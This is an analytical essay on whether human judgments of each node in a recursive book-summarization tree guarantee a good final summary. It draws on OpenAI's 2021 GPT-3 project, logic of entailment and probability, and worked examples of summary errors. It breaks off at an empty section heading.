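# Whether judging each node of a summarization tree adds up to judging the whole summary

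## How a book is summarized in a tree and what each judge sees

A language model that can read only a few pages at a time can still summarize a long book in steps. It first summarizes each short section of the book, then summarizes batches of those summaries, and repeats this until a single summary remains. These steps form a summarization tree, in which each step is a node with an input text and an output summary. The leaves summarize the book's own text, and the root produces the summary of the whole book. Every node above the leaves, including the root, works only from summaries.

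Dividing the work also makes it quicker for people to check. A person who hasn't read the book can compare one node's summary with the text it came from in a few minutes. This is a local judgment. A whole-summary judgment is a verdict on the final summary by someone who knows the entire book, which takes many hours to read. Whether good local judgments at every node add up to a good whole-summary judgment became a practical question in September 2021, with a project at the AI company OpenAI. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize novels in a tree, using human judgments of single nodes.

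### Building the tree

GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but the books in the training set, most of them fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues therefore used a short program that follows a fixed procedure. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. Otherwise, the program splits it into chunks of similar length and applies the same procedure to each chunk, splitting again any that are still too long. The program then joins the chunk summaries in order, and the model summarizes the result.

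The program tries to cut at natural breaks, such as chapter ends and blank lines, but doesn't always succeed. A random seed shifts the cuts, so one book can yield several different trees. Wu and colleagues found that moving the cuts alone caused significant variation in the final summaries.

The height of a node is the number of steps from it down to the furthest leaf below it, so leaves have height 0. For an average book the tree has roughly these dimensions:

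| Height | What the node summarizes | Longest summary allowed | Nodes per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 3 (usually the root) | The summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The count of three nodes at height 2 is an estimate from dividing 20 by 8; the other figures come from Wu and colleagues. Trees rarely reach height 4 or more. Each step is meant to shorten its input by a factor of five to ten, and by less near the top, where a node may join as few as two summaries.

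The root's input is three summaries of at most 384 tokens each, or about 1,150 tokens in total, while the leaves cover some 120,000 tokens of original text. The judge at the root therefore reads about a hundredth of the book's length, all of it written by the model. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, which takes its counts from OpenAI's demonstration page, reports that the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and then a final summary of 116 words. A judge at the root of that tree compares the 116-word summary with the 692 words below it and does not see the play's text.

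A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to understand on its own because the reader does not know who the characters are or what they want. Wu and colleagues therefore put previous context, which consists of summaries of earlier parts of the book, before each node's own input. These summaries come from nodes at the same depth, meaning the same number of steps below the root. For instance, a leaf that covers pages 5 and 6 comes with the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. They also tried using the earlier text itself, but this worked worse because so little of it fit in the model's window.

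Summaries take up room too, and the program drops the oldest when they no longer fit. A leaf needs about 600 tokens for its passage and up to 128 for its summary, which leaves about 1,300 for previous context. That is enough for ten leaf summaries of the maximum length, or twenty of half that length. Late in a book of 200 leaves, the previous context covers perhaps the preceding tenth of the story. Neither the model nor a judge who sees only the model's input can see anything the author set up before that.

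### What the judge has to decide

The judges were paid by the hour and fluent in English, and most were native speakers. For a given node, they either wrote a summary or compared summaries the model produced from the same input. They also rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Their guidelines listed three main criteria and a less important fourth.

Accuracy requires that everything in the summary faithfully reflect the passage. Coverage requires that the summary include only important information and omit nothing more important than what it includes. Coherence requires that the summary be clear, unambiguous and logical when read without the passage. Abstraction means describing larger arcs and themes where possible, instead of listing one event after another. It applies mainly higher in the tree, and Wu and colleagues let each judge decide how much weight to give it.

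Judges were also told to allow for length, so they judged a 100-token summary by how well it used 100 tokens. Each summary was supposed to follow naturally from the previous context and mark a reader's uncertainty in square brackets, for example with "maybe". With these brackets, a node's summary can pass doubts as well as assertions up the tree.

The judge applies all of this only to the summary and the node's direct input. At a leaf, the input is a passage of the book, and an accurate summary is true to that passage. From height 1 upward, the input is a string of summaries, and an accurate summary is true to those summaries, regardless of what the book says. If a leaf summary names the wrong murderer, a height-1 summary that repeats the name counts as accurate, and one that gives the right name counts as inaccurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let judges consult the book where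 needed, but they decided against it because the models had a short context and because it would have required extra software and more work from judges.

In practice, the judges sometimes had more context than the rule provided for. For the opening passages of a book, they usually worked through consecutive leaves in one sitting, so they had read more of the story than the model was given for each summary. Wu and colleagues later called this one of their mistakes, partly because it gave people and the model slightly different tasks.

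Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate summaries that people had written. They used the judgments to train a separate reward model to predict which of two summaries a judge would prefer. They then trained the summarizer to write summaries with a high predicted preference, using reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behavior to earn a higher score. Each summary was a complete training episode with its own reward, and no reward passed to any other node in the tree. A leaf summary that leaves out a clue on which the ending depends therefore loses no reward when the root summary later goes wrong. The root summary can also earn full reward for faithfully summarizing poor material.

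### Why anyone would judge in parts

The main reason is the time it takes to read a book. A judge took more than 12 hours on average to read one and more than another hour to summarize it, which together was over 50 times as long as a single node's task. Reading a leaf took about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries took another minute and a half. In the time available to the project, people completed about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons of nodes. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the same time people could have written summaries of at most 2,000 books.

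This comparison makes the tree look somewhat better than it is, since a person who has read a book could write or judge several summaries of it, spreading the reading time across them. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, but found it difficult to get several distinct summaries of one book from the same person.

It also compares only single tasks. Checking every node of one tree would take much longer. At four minutes for each of 200 leaves, the leaves alone would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book. Wu and colleagues instead sampled nodes for judgment and relied on the model to generalize to the rest. They had some support for this, since models trained only on the first height-1 node of each book and the leaves beneath it did about as well on full books as models trained on nodes from the entire tree. But the project never produced a tree in which every node had passed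 inspection, so such a tree is an idealization.

Whatever the total hours needed to check every node, two hundred people can share the work, and none of them needs to know the book. A longer book adds nodes without making any one judge's task longer. Local judgment would still be useful if the model had a larger window than GPT-3's. A model that could fit an entire novel in its window could summarize it in one pass, but a person checking the summary against the novel would still have 12 hours of reading to do.

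OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), which announced the project, presented it as a test of how people might supervise AI systems whose output is too long or too difficult to evaluate directly, and described it as the first large-scale empirical attempt of its kind. It also said that people looking for mistakes can trace an event in the final summary down the tree to the place in the book where it came from.

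This kind of supervision, in which many judges with limited context each check a small part of a large piece of work, is called factored oversight. It grew out of two proposals from 2018. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. The model then learns from the combined answers, and the cycle repeats with the better model. If a question is about a document too large for one person, the subquestions can be about smaller and smaller parts of it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate a system trained on a harder one. Their example was a system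 that writes fantasy novels. Instead of reading each novel in full, the judge would receive a plot summary, an account of the character development and a grammar check. The research organization Ought pursued a related idea with human participants. The aim of its *Factored Cognition* is to solve hard problems by combining small contributions from people who do not know the whole problem. Ought (2020) applied this to evaluation by showing each judge a single step of an argument. Wu and colleagues regarded their tree as a form of both 2018 proposals, with a fixed way of splitting the task and training that began at the leaves.

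### The premise and its two readings

The premise behind all this can be put precisely. Take a book B and a tree that summarizes it. Each node v has an input x(v) and a summary s(v), and r is the root. Let Good(s, x) mean that a careful judge who has read the text x would find s a good summary of it. A local judgment at v tests Good(s(v), x(v)). A whole-summary judgment tests Good(s(r), B). The premise is then:

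*If Good(s(v), x(v)) holds at every node v, then Good(s(r), B) holds.*

The local judgment at the root and the whole-summary judgment are about the same summary, but each is based on comparing it with a different text. This does not affect coherence, which a judge assesses from the summary alone. Accuracy and coverage depend on the text used for comparison, so a verdict on either may change when the text does.

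On the strong reading, the premise guarantees that for any book, if every node in the tree passes its local judgment, the final summary is a good summary of the book. The natural way to prove this would be by induction on height. A leaf that passes is a good summary of its stretch of the book, since the judge compared it with that stretch (leaving aside the previous context, which the model wrote). If a higher node receives good summaries of their own stretches and summarizes them well, it should also have summarized the combined stretch well, and the same step can be repeated up to the root. This step assumes that a good summary of good summaries is a good summary of the original. Leike and colleagues suggested a similar argument for recursive reward modeling. They wrote that if one could bound the accumulation of errors, one could argue for the whole hierarchy of systems in the way mathematicians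 argue by induction, but they left open whether errors do accumulate.

On the weak reading, the premise is that passing the local judgments makes a good root summary more likely, by enough to make the judgments useful for training a model or choosing between summaries. Christiano and colleagues asked for no more than this from iterated amplification. If ten copies of a model together did only 10% better than one copy, the model would still have something to learn from. The weak reading was also enough for the book project, whose full-book summaries were well below human ones on average but good enough to make that reading plausible. Wu and colleagues claimed no guarantee, and warned that splitting the task could be "fundamentally limiting".

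The two readings require different evidence. A single tree that passes every local judgment but misrepresents its book refutes the guarantee, and one can construct such a tree on paper. Isolated failures, however many, do not refute the weak reading. Testing it requires measuring how often, and how closely, verdicts on nodes agree with those of people who have read the whole book.

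## When accuracy at every node guarantees accuracy at the top

The inductive argument for the premise depends on the claim that a good summary of good summaries is a good summary of the original. "Good" covers several criteria. The claim can be proved for accuracy alone, provided that accuracy means something stricter than the faithfulness to the passage that Wu and colleagues asked for.

### Accuracy as entailment

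The stricter standard is entailment. A text entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible situation in which the whole text is true, with the meanings of the words held fixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a similar definition and contrasts it with "entailment by democracy", which is based on what people ordinarily infer. The definition also works for fiction, since a novel's text is true in the imagined situations where its story happened.

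For example, "Anna sold the house in March and moved in with her sister" entails that Anna sold the house and that she has a sister. It does not entail that Anna needed money, though many readers would guess so.

The proof uses two properties of entailment. First, if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, because whenever A is true, B is true, and therefore so is C. Second, if A entails B, then A together with more text still entails B, because the extra text only narrows the situations to consider.

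Suppose every node's input entails its summary, and ignore previous context for the moment. Let B(v) be the stretch of the book that lies beneath node v. The claim to prove is that B(v) entails s(v) at every node, and the proof goes by induction on height:

- At height 0, the input x(v) is the stretch B(v) itself, so the local judgment has already established the claim.
- At a greater height, assume the claim for all lower nodes. The input x(v) consists of the summaries from the nodes directly below. Each of those summaries follows from its own stretch of the book, and B(v) contains all of these stretches, so B(v) entails the whole of x(v). The local judgment at v established that x(v) entails s(v). By chaining, B(v) entails s(v).

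At the root, B(v) is the entire book, so the book entails the final summary. This holds for a tree of any height, as long as every step is an entailment.

### Adding previous context

Previous context adds links between nodes at the same depth, which turns the tree into a directed graph. A cycle in that graph would invalidate the proof. If two summaries each served as evidence for the other, both could contain the same made-up claim and still be judged accurate.

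The order of work rules this out. The program finishes the summary of one chunk, including everything beneath it, before it starts on the next chunk, and it summarizes the joined result last. If we number the nodes in the order the model summarizes them, each node's input contains only book text and lower-numbered summaries. The induction is on these numbers instead of height. If the book entails all the summaries before number k, it entails the input of node k, and therefore node k's summary.

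For nodes below the root, the conclusion becomes slightly weaker. A summary follows from the book up to the end of its stretch, not from that stretch alone. For instance, a leaf summary may name a character whom the passage calls only "the doctor". The root has no previous context because it is the only node at its depth.

The proof still holds despite two quirks of the project. When the program drops old summaries, a node has less input, and a claim that needed the missing text should fail its local judgment. Judges at the opening leaves had often read more of the story than the model was given, but if they used that extra reading, they were still checking the summary against the book.

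### What the proof requires

For this guarantee to hold, judges must check every node and make no mistakes. Each sentence must also mean the same thing in its summary as in its source, and keep that meaning when it becomes part of another node's input. "He confesses" may be clear in a summary about a butler but misleading once the program joins that summary to one about a doctor. Wu and colleagues' guidelines covered part of this by asking for pronouns that a naive reader could resolve, but words can change meaning with context even when every pronoun is clear.

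A further requirement is that the text be consistent. A text that contradicts itself is true in no possible situation, so by definition it entails every sentence. A novel in which a character's eyes change color between chapters would formally support any summary. No sensible judge would apply the definition this way, and judges can avoid the problem by setting the conflicting details aside. Contradictions can also help judges find errors. If the book is consistent, summaries correctly judged accurate cannot contradict each other, so a contradiction in a node's input means that some earlier judge made a mistake. Wu and colleagues mentioned contradictory inputs as a case where judges would have gained from consulting the book.

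Real summaries are least likely to meet the requirement that support be strict. In *The Logic of Conditionals*, the philosopher Ernest Adams (1965) distinguished strict justification, where the speaker's knowledge makes an assertion certain, from probabilistic justification, where it makes the assertion only probable. Much of a plot summary is justified only probabilistically. If Ellen packs a suitcase and takes down her wedding photograph, a summarizer might well write that she is leaving her husband, and a reasonable judge would accept it.

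### Why probable support does not chain

The proof fails if "entails" is replaced with "makes very probable". William Roche gives an example in *Evidential support, transitivity, and screening-off*, using a card drawn from a standard deck. If the card is a heart, it is certainly red. If it is red, the probability that it is a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1/2. But if it is a heart, that probability is zero.

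Having the judge demand stronger support than 1/2 does not help, as a case adapted from Adams shows. Suppose that in one chapter a politician, Smith, promises to retire if his rival, Brown, wins the election. Smith dies a week before the vote, and Brown wins. The leaf summaries include the promise and Brown's victory but omit the death. In the summary at the node above, Brown wins and Smith retires.

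Suppose 100 equally likely stories fit the leaf summaries. Smith retires in 98 of them, breaks the promise in one, and is dead in one. Given the chapter, the leaf summaries are certain, and given the leaf summaries, Smith's retirement is 98% probable. A judge who required 95% at each step would accept both steps, even though the probability that Smith retires, given the chapter, is zero.

The chain fails because added text can undermine probable support, though it cannot undermine entailment. As Adams pointed out, more information can make a previously reasonable conclusion unreasonable. A book always contains more than its summaries, and any of the omitted text might reveal that a claim that seemed probable from the rest is badly wrong.

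Hedging does not restore the proof either. With the bracketed "maybe" from the guidelines, "Smith [maybe] retires" would be a fair report of the leaf summaries, but a reader of the chapter knows that Smith is dead.

Probable support does chain in some circumstances. Roche describes one, called screening off. In a tree, it means that once we know whether the lower summary is true, the text beneath it doesn't change how probable the higher claim is. Even then, the support weakens at each step. Two steps at 95% guarantee only about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), so a claim can fall below the standard that each step met. Screening off does not hold in the election story, because Smith's death directly affects whether Smith retires. It will rarely hold for summaries of a novel, because the details they omit often concern the same people and events.

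Adams also identified a weaker form of chaining that is safe. If the passage makes the lower summary probable, and the passage and the lower summary together make the higher claim probable, then the passage makes the higher claim probable. But a judge needs the original passage to check the second condition, and a judge working locally above the leaves does not see the passage.

### How far judges' mistakes can add up

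Uncertainty about a judge's verdict is easier to handle than uncertainty in the support itself. Suppose judges apply the strict standard but sometimes pass a summary that its input doesn't entail. The proof still shows that the root is accurate if all the verdicts are correct, so we only need to know how likely they are to all be correct.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses two examples to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John on a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, then Mary must be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary is 90% likely to beat John at tennis, and John is 80% likely to beat Sue, nothing follows about Mary's match with Sue. The first inference works because having a higher mark is a transitive relation, which beating someone at tennis is not. Entailment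 is also transitive, so a fallible judge of entailment is like someone with uncertain information about marks.

Edgington explains the 70% with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, that must fit lengthwise in a box of length 1. They overlap by at least 0.7 however one arranges them. More generally, define the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is then at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces this result to Patrick Suppes in 1966 and presents it as a central theorem of Adams's probability logic.

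For a summarization tree, the premises are that the verdict at each relevant node was correct, and the conclusion is that the book entails a given claim in the root summary. If the claim rests on *m* steps, and each verdict is wrong with probability at most *e*, then:

*Probability that the book does not support the claim ≤ m × e*

The bound doesn't assume that judges make their mistakes independently. They might all stumble over the same confusing chapter, and it would still hold.

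In a tree of height 3, a root claim that comes from a single passage depends on four steps: one leaf, one node at height 1, one at height 2, and the root. If the verdict on each step has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most an 8% chance of being unsupported. If mistakes are independent and each has exactly a 2% chance, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 7.8%, so the 8% bound is only slightly too high.

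The bound is much weaker for a whole summary. Suppose the root summary makes 20 claims, each from a different leaf. Together they may rest on 20 leaves, 20 nodes at height 1, three at height 2 and the root, for a total of 44 steps. The chance that at least one of the 20 claims is unsupported could then be as high as 88%. For a claim that rests on all of the roughly 220 nodes, the bound is about 440%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

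A claim that something never happens, such as "Anna never learns who her father was", would need support from every node. Every leaf summary would have to say that Anna doesn't learn it in that passage, because a summary can leave out an event that happened. Few summarizers would write such summaries, so a strict judge at the root would have to reject many ordinary sentences containing "never" or "only".

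Adams and Levine showed that if a conclusion needs all of its premises, and each has uncertainty *e*, then using more than about 1/*e* premises leaves no guarantee about the conclusion. At 2% uncertainty, the limit is 50 premises. To bring the bound for 220 nodes down to 10%, judges could wrongly pass no more than about one summary in 2,200.

A useless bound doesn't mean the claim is probably false. If all the mistakes fell on the same few books, most trees would contain none. If the mistakes were independent, a tree of 220 nodes would contain at least one about 99% of the time, but that mistake might affect a sentence that never reached the root, or let through a claim that happened to be true. This resembles the paradox of the preface, which Edgington mentions, where an author believes each statement in a book but is sure that the book contains an error.

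Repeating a fact in the book does not necessarily lower the bound on error. Suppose two passages in different parts of a book both establish that Anna is a doctor, and the fact reaches the root by two separate routes of three nodes each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a refined theorem under which a premise counts for less when another can stand in for it. Here each of the six lower verdicts counts for half, and the root's verdict counts in full. The bound is again 8%, the same as for a single route, because in the worst case both routes fail together. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of error would be about 2.3%, most of it from the root. Two routes are therefore a safeguard only if whatever misleads the judge on one is unlikely to do so on the other.

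The 2% in these examples is also harder to achieve than it sounds. It has to be the share of passing summaries that are unsupported, which depends on the model as well as the judges. If one summary in ten is unsupported, and the judges pass every supported summary and catch four out of five unsupported ones, about 2% of the summaries that pass are still unsupported.

### How the four criteria compare

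Accuracy at every node therefore guarantees accuracy at the top when the proof's conditions hold, and occasional mistakes by the judges do little damage to claims that rest on only a few steps. But an accurate summary can still be useless. "A woman goes on a journey" is accurate for any text in which a woman goes on one, and an empty summary contains nothing false. The proof would also apply to a tree that reduced every novel to one bland, accurate sentence.

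The judge at the root can tell whether the final summary is coherent without the verdicts on lower nodes, so coherence needs no proof by induction. Incoherent summaries lower in the tree still do some indirect harm, because a judge cannot tell what a muddled sentence entails.

Abstraction is also partly visible at the root. A judge can see there whether a summary describes a larger arc or merely lists events, but must know the story to tell whether the arc is the right one. Abstraction also conflicts with strict accuracy. Wu and colleagues noted that any one sentence of a narrative tends to be a very low-level description, so a summarizer must go beyond what the sentences state to name a theme. For example, a series of chilly dinners may suggest that a marriage is failing, but does not entail it. A judge who insisted on entailment would reject much of what makes a summary read like one, but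 once judges allow reasonable interpretation, accuracy at every node no longer guarantees accuracy at the top.

There is no comparable proof for coverage, because what counts as important depends on the text the judge can see. The nearest result concerns running summaries, which a model rewrites each time it reads a new stretch of text. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) fixed a target in advance, such as the answers to a set of questions about a scientific paper. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the information about the target that is lost after *t* steps is at most *t* times the largest loss allowed at any one step. This bound has the same form as the one for accuracy, but it requires measuring the loss at every step against the final target, which was possible during training because the scoring model had access to that target. They also showed that a summarizer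 that picks the best summary at each step, without regard to later steps, can fill its limited space with details from the first passage and leave no room for what the target requires. A judge at a leaf has no such target and doesn't know how the book ends, so they can only assess what seems important in the passage.

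## How a summary can match its input and misstate the book

Accuracy carries up the tree only if each input strictly supports its summary and words keep their meaning from one node to the next. Stories often break both conditions. A passage may be unclear without the pages around it, or a later chapter may reveal that it was false. Even true statements can mislead once a summarizer drops the links between them or changes their order. A reasonable judge who compares a summary with its input may therefore approve one that anyone who knew the book would reject.

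### Passages that are unclear on their own

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine, Elizabeth Bennet, for her hand. Only the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance with her. Wu and colleagues report that in their model's leaf summary of the passage, he asked for "her hand in marriage".

A judge who required strict support would reject that summary, because a request for someone's hand isn't necessarily a marriage proposal. But many sensible judges would accept it, since modern readers usually take the phrase to mean marriage.

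Wu and colleagues describe only the leaf, but the mistake could carry into summaries higher in the tree. Elizabeth receives several marriage proposals in the novel, so one more would not look strange among ten or more leaf summaries. The mistake is also more likely to survive than the truth, because the next summary would probably leave out an event as small as a dance, while a judge who cares about coverage would expect that summary to include a proposal.

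A more cautious leaf summary might repeat the phrase "He asks for her hand," which is strictly accurate. The next judge reads those words without the passage and would probably accept "He proposes to her" as a fair paraphrase. Both summaries would pass, but the second would be wrong because the meaning of "hand" changed between them.

Previous context sometimes helps. If the summaries of the preceding pages mention a ball, the leaf judge has a reason to doubt the proposal. But they will mention the ball only if the model kept it when it summarized those pages.

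### Romeo's poison

The final summary in OpenAI's demonstration tree for *Romeo and Juliet* contains a much worse mistake, which a software developer quotes in Panofind's *Summary of Documents*: "Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave." In the play, he buys the poison to kill himself. According to the synopsis in Folger Shakespeare Library's *Romeo and Juliet*, he hears that Juliet is dead and takes his own life in her family's tomb. The false sentence makes up 9 of the summary's 116 words.

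The probable source is the end of Act 5, Scene 1, just after Romeo buys the poison from an apothecary. In the text at Unotate, he tells the poison to "go with me / To Juliet's grave, for there must I use thee". The line doesn't specify who will be poisoned, and Juliet is the only person it mentions besides Romeo himself.

The scene contains clues to the real victim. A few lines earlier, the apothecary tells Romeo to "drink it off" and promises that it would kill him even if he had the strength of twenty men. Romeo has asked for a poison that will leave the "life-weary taker" dead. The mention of Juliet's grave also suggests that she is already dead. The plainest clue is near the start of the scene, where a servant tells Romeo that Juliet's body lies in the family vault. The scene has about 90 lines, and an average leaf in this tree covered about 350 words, so the scene probably took up two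 leaves. The leaf with the poison may have included the servant's news only as previous context, or not at all.

The two ends of this chain come from the play and the final sentence. The steps between them are inferred, since the error could have entered at any of the tree's three levels: the 72 leaves, the seven nodes at height 1, or the root.

| Where the false claim first appeared | Evidence against it in that judge's input | Could judges higher up catch it? |
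|---|---|---|
| Leaf | The apothecary tells Romeo to drink the poison, and Juliet already has a grave | Only if other summaries in their input mention her reported death or his suicide |
| Height 1 | The leaf summary of the purchase gives no victim, and nearby ones probably cover her reported death and his suicide | At the root, only if another part of the input casts doubt on it |
| Root | None of the seven summaries has Romeo planning to kill Juliet | There is no higher judge |

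The error seems most likely to have entered at the leaf, because the final sentence stays close to the wording of Romeo's speech. If so, the leaf judge had the best chance of catching it and needed only to read the passage closely.

The judge at height 1 would have had a weaker case. The last of the seven nodes probably covered roughly the final act, so its ten or so leaf summaries should have included Romeo drinking the poison himself. That would make the false claim suspicious but wouldn't contradict it, since Romeo could have bought the poison for one purpose and used it for another. If the claim was already in a leaf summary, repeating it counted as accurate at both higher levels.

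Many judges at the root would have spotted the error anyway, because they know how the play ends. With an unfamiliar novel, they would have had only the seven summaries to judge from. The model made the error even though, as OpenAI notes, its published samples came from works in GPT-3's training data.

Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* reprints another summary from the same tree, which contains a subtler error. It covers part of the balcony scene in so much detail that it is probably a leaf summary. Juliet asks Romeo whether he is Romeo and a Montague, and "Romeo says that he is neither." In the play, he answers that he is neither if she dislikes either name. The leaf judge could see that the condition is missing, but might not fail a summary that otherwise reports the exchange correctly. At height 1, "Romeo hides his identity from Juliet" would be a reasonable reading of that sentence,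 although in the play she knows who he is.

### Names, pronouns and statements that stand alone

The *Romeo and Juliet* summary also gets a character wrong. According to the passages that Panofind quotes, Capulet invites "Romeo and his love, Juliet" to a feast, where Romeo then sees Juliet and falls in love with her. In the play, Romeo loves Rosaline before the feast. A judge at the root could have suspected this error from the summary alone, because it calls Juliet Romeo's love before he first sees her.

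Most mix-ups leave no such clue. Wu and colleagues listed the problems their judges reported, roughly in order of frequency and severity, and confusion between characters came first. The model attributed characters' actions to others and got their relationships wrong. Sometimes it gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or the author. Wu and colleagues blamed misread pronouns and long dialogues, and thought joining summaries probably made the confusion worse.

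One example is Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, whose narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one final summary, the crash kills Mo, Finn's best friend, who survives in the novel. The summary also has Vance searching for "his brother Oz", though Oz is Finn's brother and Vance is her sister's boyfriend. People who had read the book gave this summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy.

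Wu and colleagues print the final summary without the nodes beneath it, but the first mistake could plausibly have started in a leaf summary. Finn tells the story as "I", and many passages will name her friends without naming her. A summary needs clear pronouns, so the summarizer has to replace "I" with a name. If it uses Mo, and the previous context doesn't identify the narrator, the leaf judge may not notice. The story still holds together after that, with a ghost called Mo instead of Finn, as in the final summary, where Mo dies and later watches her mother at a wedding.

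Replacing "I" with a name is a form of decontextualization, which means rewriting a statement so that it keeps its meaning on its own. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) studied this for programs that check AI-written text one claim at a time. One of their examples is a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough to identify her, because a document about someone else with that name could seem to confirm the claim.

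Gunjal and Durrett require a good rewrite to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original claim was in its context. It must also add as little as possible, so that as many relevant documents as possible can still confirm it. Adding Jansson's birth date would help identify her, but a document about her that didn't give the date would no longer support the claim.

Gunjal and Durrett measured how often rewrites add too much by having a model rewrite 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers under two different prompts. Where a rewrite had absorbed a second fact, they generated an article that supported the original claim but left that fact out. With a simple prompt, 13.4% of all claims went from supported to unsupported because of the rewrite. A more restrictive prompt lowered this to 3.9%. They then checked these cases by hand and judged that the rewrite really did contain too much in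 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from the restrictive one, or about 10% and 2% of all claims.

Summaries involve a similar trade-off, because every added detail takes up space and could be wrong. A leaf summary is also written with less context. The rewriting model had the whole answer from which the claim came, while a leaf summary is based only on its passage and some earlier summaries. "Her hand in marriage" is a failed decontextualization because it makes sense without the chapter but has the wrong meaning.

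### What later pages overturn

A passage can be clear and later turn out to be false. Wu and colleagues include a final summary of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* in which Harry lives with his aunt and uncle because "his parents were killed in a car crash". His aunt and uncle told him this, but in the fourth chapter he learns that the wizard Voldemort murdered his parents.

An early passage treats the crash as ordinary background, so a leaf summary that repeats it matches its input. A judge who had just read the first chapter, which points to the truth, might object to that summary, but a judge who saw only that passage would not. Hagrid's correction comes two chapters later, so the crash and the correction may well fall under different height-1 nodes, and each node can then have an accurate summary of its own.

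The two accounts could first appear in the same input at height 2 or the root. If both had survived to that point, the judge there would see the conflict and could work out that the later account was true. The published summary does not mention Voldemort, so either the correction dropped out on the way up, or it reached the root and the model left it out. If it dropped out on the way up, every judge could have passed the summary it was given, and the omission would still have caused the error, much as leaving out Smith's death did in the election story.

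The model's general knowledge did not prevent it from misstating the book. When Wu and colleagues gave it a version with many characters renamed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

The same summary contains a second false lead. Harry "realizes Snape is after the Sorcerer's Stone", but Professor Snape is trying to protect it and Professor Quirrell is the thief. Harry is sure of this at the time, and the author wants the reader to believe it too. "Suspects" would have been correct before and after the truth comes out, but "realizes" implies that Harry is right. A leaf judge who had not read the ending would have little reason to object to "realizes".

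One defense is to attribute every claim to whoever makes it. "Harry has been told that his parents died in a car crash" stays true whatever later chapters reveal. A judge applying strict support to fiction should require the same attribution, because a passage in which a character tells a story entails only that the character told it.

Attribution becomes awkward when the person who might be lying is the narrator. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the village doctor who tells the story is the murderer, and he leaves the killing out of his account of his last visit to the victim. A leaf summary might read "The doctor leaves Ackroyd alive in his study and walks home", and most judges would accept it. At the next height, "Someone kills Ackroyd after the doctor leaves" would also match its input. To avoid such errors, every sentence in every leaf summary would have to begin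 with something like "The doctor claims that", which takes up room in summaries that have little to spare. If a higher summary dropped those words, a strict judge would fail it, but most judges would think it had only tightened the prose.

The correction in Christie's novel has a better chance of reaching the root than Hagrid's, because it is the solution to the murder and comes at the end. A judge at the root could then see that the confession contradicts the earlier account. Revelations that matter less to the plot are more likely to be dropped, which leaves the claims they were supposed to correct in the summary.

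Similarly, Wu and colleagues' judges reported that the model occasionally picked a quotation that misrepresented a character, such as one who was hiding their identity by acting like somebody else. A judge who checks the passage will find the quoted words there, but to see that they mislead, the judge has to know about the disguise, which the author may have introduced many leaves earlier or may not reveal until many leaves later.

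### Flashbacks and changes of scene

The program joins summaries in page order, which may differ from the order of events. Wu and colleagues found that the model handled flashbacks and scene changes badly. One of their examples is Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, which moves back and forth through its main character's life.

In one final summary, Gifty's "brother Buzz" dies of a heroin overdose three months after their parents move to America. In the next paragraph, Nana injures himself playing basketball, becomes addicted to painkillers and also dies of a heroin overdose. In the human-written summary, Gifty has only one brother, Nana, who is injured playing in high school, years after the move. The model appears to have turned one death into two and placed the first years too early. Readers of the book gave the summary 4 out of 7 for accuracy.

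If one leaf summary mentions the death of Buzz and another, from a different part of the book, mentions the death of Nana, the summaries may not show that Buzz and Nana are the same person. Combining the two deaths into one would then look like an error to a judge above the leaves who had only the summaries.

Previous context can make a change of scene more misleading. A version of the model trained only to imitate human summaries wrote a summary of Jennifer Weiner's *Big Summer* that begins with Christina, who has a baby and moves to a cottage. Christina then takes a job with Leela and worries about how people online will react to her body. In the novel, the job belongs to Daphne, the main character. Most likely, the story had moved to Daphne in a passage that did not name her, while the previous context was still about Christina. A judge with the same previous context could easily have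 made the same mistake. The summary scored 2.5 for accuracy.

The model also made up details based on its knowledge of other books. Its summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, included characters from the original trilogy who are not in the prequel. Judges can catch that sort of error at the leaf because the names are not in the input. The mistake about Christina is harder to catch because her name is in the input and only its connection to the passage is wrong.

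### True statements without their links

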